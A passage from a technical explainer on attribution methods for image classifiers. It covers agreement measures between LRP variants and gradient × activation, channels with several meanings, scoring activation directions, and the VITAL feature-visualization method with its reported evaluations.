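| DeepLIFT | 0.7 | 1 | Dark shape |
| Activation | 0.1 | 1 | Keyboard keys |

No single measure of agreement is enough. The z⁺ rule has a perfect rank correlation with gradient × activation but misses the strongest evidence against the class. In a real layer with hundreds of channels, the rank correlation may also depend mostly on the order of channels that hardly matter. The overlap of the top $k$ channels avoids this problem, but it depends on $k$ and should be compared with the overlap expected by chance, which averages $k^2/n$ out of $n$ channels. Sign agreement is most useful for channels with large scores, since the sign of a score near zero can easily change.

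Taking absolute values before computing a correlation hides changes of sign. For example, Gibaru and Nyiri used absolute scores when they compared pixel heatmaps for the two most likely classes. The heatmaps from the corrected LRP-αβ rule (α = 2, β = 1) had a correlation of 1.00. However, this rule can produce negative scores, so a pixel that supported one class and opposed the other would still have counted as agreement.

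Highly correlated heatmaps can still differ in quality. Heatmaps from Sinkhorn relevance propagation had a rank correlation of 0.82 with those from z⁺ but were clearly less faithful in the blurring test.

Disagreement between two methods is a sign of error only if both are meant to estimate the same quantity, for the same output and with the same reference. Ablating the disputed channels can then show which estimate was closer. Agreement between methods that share a formula is weak evidence that their scores are correct. For example, LRP-0 and gradient × activation always agree in ReLU networks, even when a saturated neuron makes both scores misleading.

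### Channels with several meanings

CRP treats each channel as one concept, but the channel that responds to both cars and coarse patterns has at least two meanings. A high relevance score for a photo doesn't by itself show which meaning the network used. If the channel were labeled "car", the explanation of an alligator prediction would be absurd.

Choosing the examples separately for each class helps, because they should show scales for "alligator" and cars for "limousine". The channel's heatmap on the photo can also help if the two patterns appear in different places. Neither solves the problem when one class uses both patterns in the same place. Conversely, several channels may represent one concept together, as Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge.

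A more general reply is to score directions instead of channels. A direction is a fixed pattern of activation across a layer, such as "A and C equally active". Suppose that the layer's activations are a sum of such patterns plus an error:

$$a_j = \sum_m f_m d_{mj} + e_j$$

where $f_m$ is the strength of pattern $m$ on this image and $d_{mj}$ is neuron $j$'s part in it. By the chain rule, gradient × activation for the pattern is

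$$R_m = f_m \sum_j d_{mj}\, \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial a_j}$$

The scores of all patterns and the error's score add up to the same total as the neuron scores. In the toy network, the activations (3, 1, 2) equal 2 × (1, 0, 1) + 1 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 0). The first pattern raises A and C equally, and their gradients are 1 and −1, so it scores 0. The other two score 1 each. The total is still 2, but the pattern scores no longer show the evidence against the class, which was −2 for C.

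This is correct, because removing the first pattern does leave the logit at 2. But it shows that the choice of directions can affect the explanation as much as the choice of scoring method. Researchers find directions by training a linear classifier to recognize a concept in labelled examples, by factorizing the activations, or by training a sparse autoencoder. The last two methods don't need labelled concepts, but someone still has to work out what each learned pattern means, and a pattern may also have several meanings.

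### Better pictures of what a neuron detects

One can also generate an image that shows what a neuron detects, instead of collecting examples. The traditional method, feature visualization, adjusts an image until it activates the neuron as strongly as possible. The results often contain repeated patterns that are hard to recognize. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) instead adjusts the image until its activations in earlier layers are distributed similarly to those of real images. For a hidden neuron, the real images are 50 patches that activate it strongly.

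These patches often share irrelevant features. For example, many of the patches for a neuron that detects animals' ears may also show grass, and matching all the activations would put grass in the picture. VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by its LRP relevance before matching the distributions. LRP's backward pass starts from the ear neuron instead of a class logit, so the scores measure relevance to that neuron. For a direction, Görgün and colleagues start LRP from the direction, at the position where the activations match it best.

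A test of VITAL on 90 hidden neurons in ResNet-50 compared each neuron's response to the generated pictures with its response to the 50 real images that activated it most. The generated picture activated the neuron more strongly in about 56% of comparisons for VITAL, 31% for a standard method and 26% for MACO, a more recent method. In a user study, 58 participants rated how well pictures generated for hidden neurons matched real image patches that activated those neurons. VITAL's pictures received about ten times as many high ratings as MACO's.

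These tests compare complete methods, so the gains may come mostly from matching distributions rather than from the relevance scores. The evidence for the scores themselves is a set of side-by-side pictures in which weighting by relevance removes irrelevant background.

Görgün and colleagues also used LRP to choose which neurons to visualize. For each of three classes, they selected the three most relevant channels in the last hidden layer. The visualizations for "zebra" showed stripes and fur, while those for "pineapple" included groups of fruit, probably because many training photos of pineapples also show other fruit.

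Removing irrelevant features can make a picture harder to recognize. Applying relevance scores to the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom, produced a picture that showed mainly the cap and lost much of the rest. People may prefer to see the whole mushroom, but the cap is probably closer to what the network uses.
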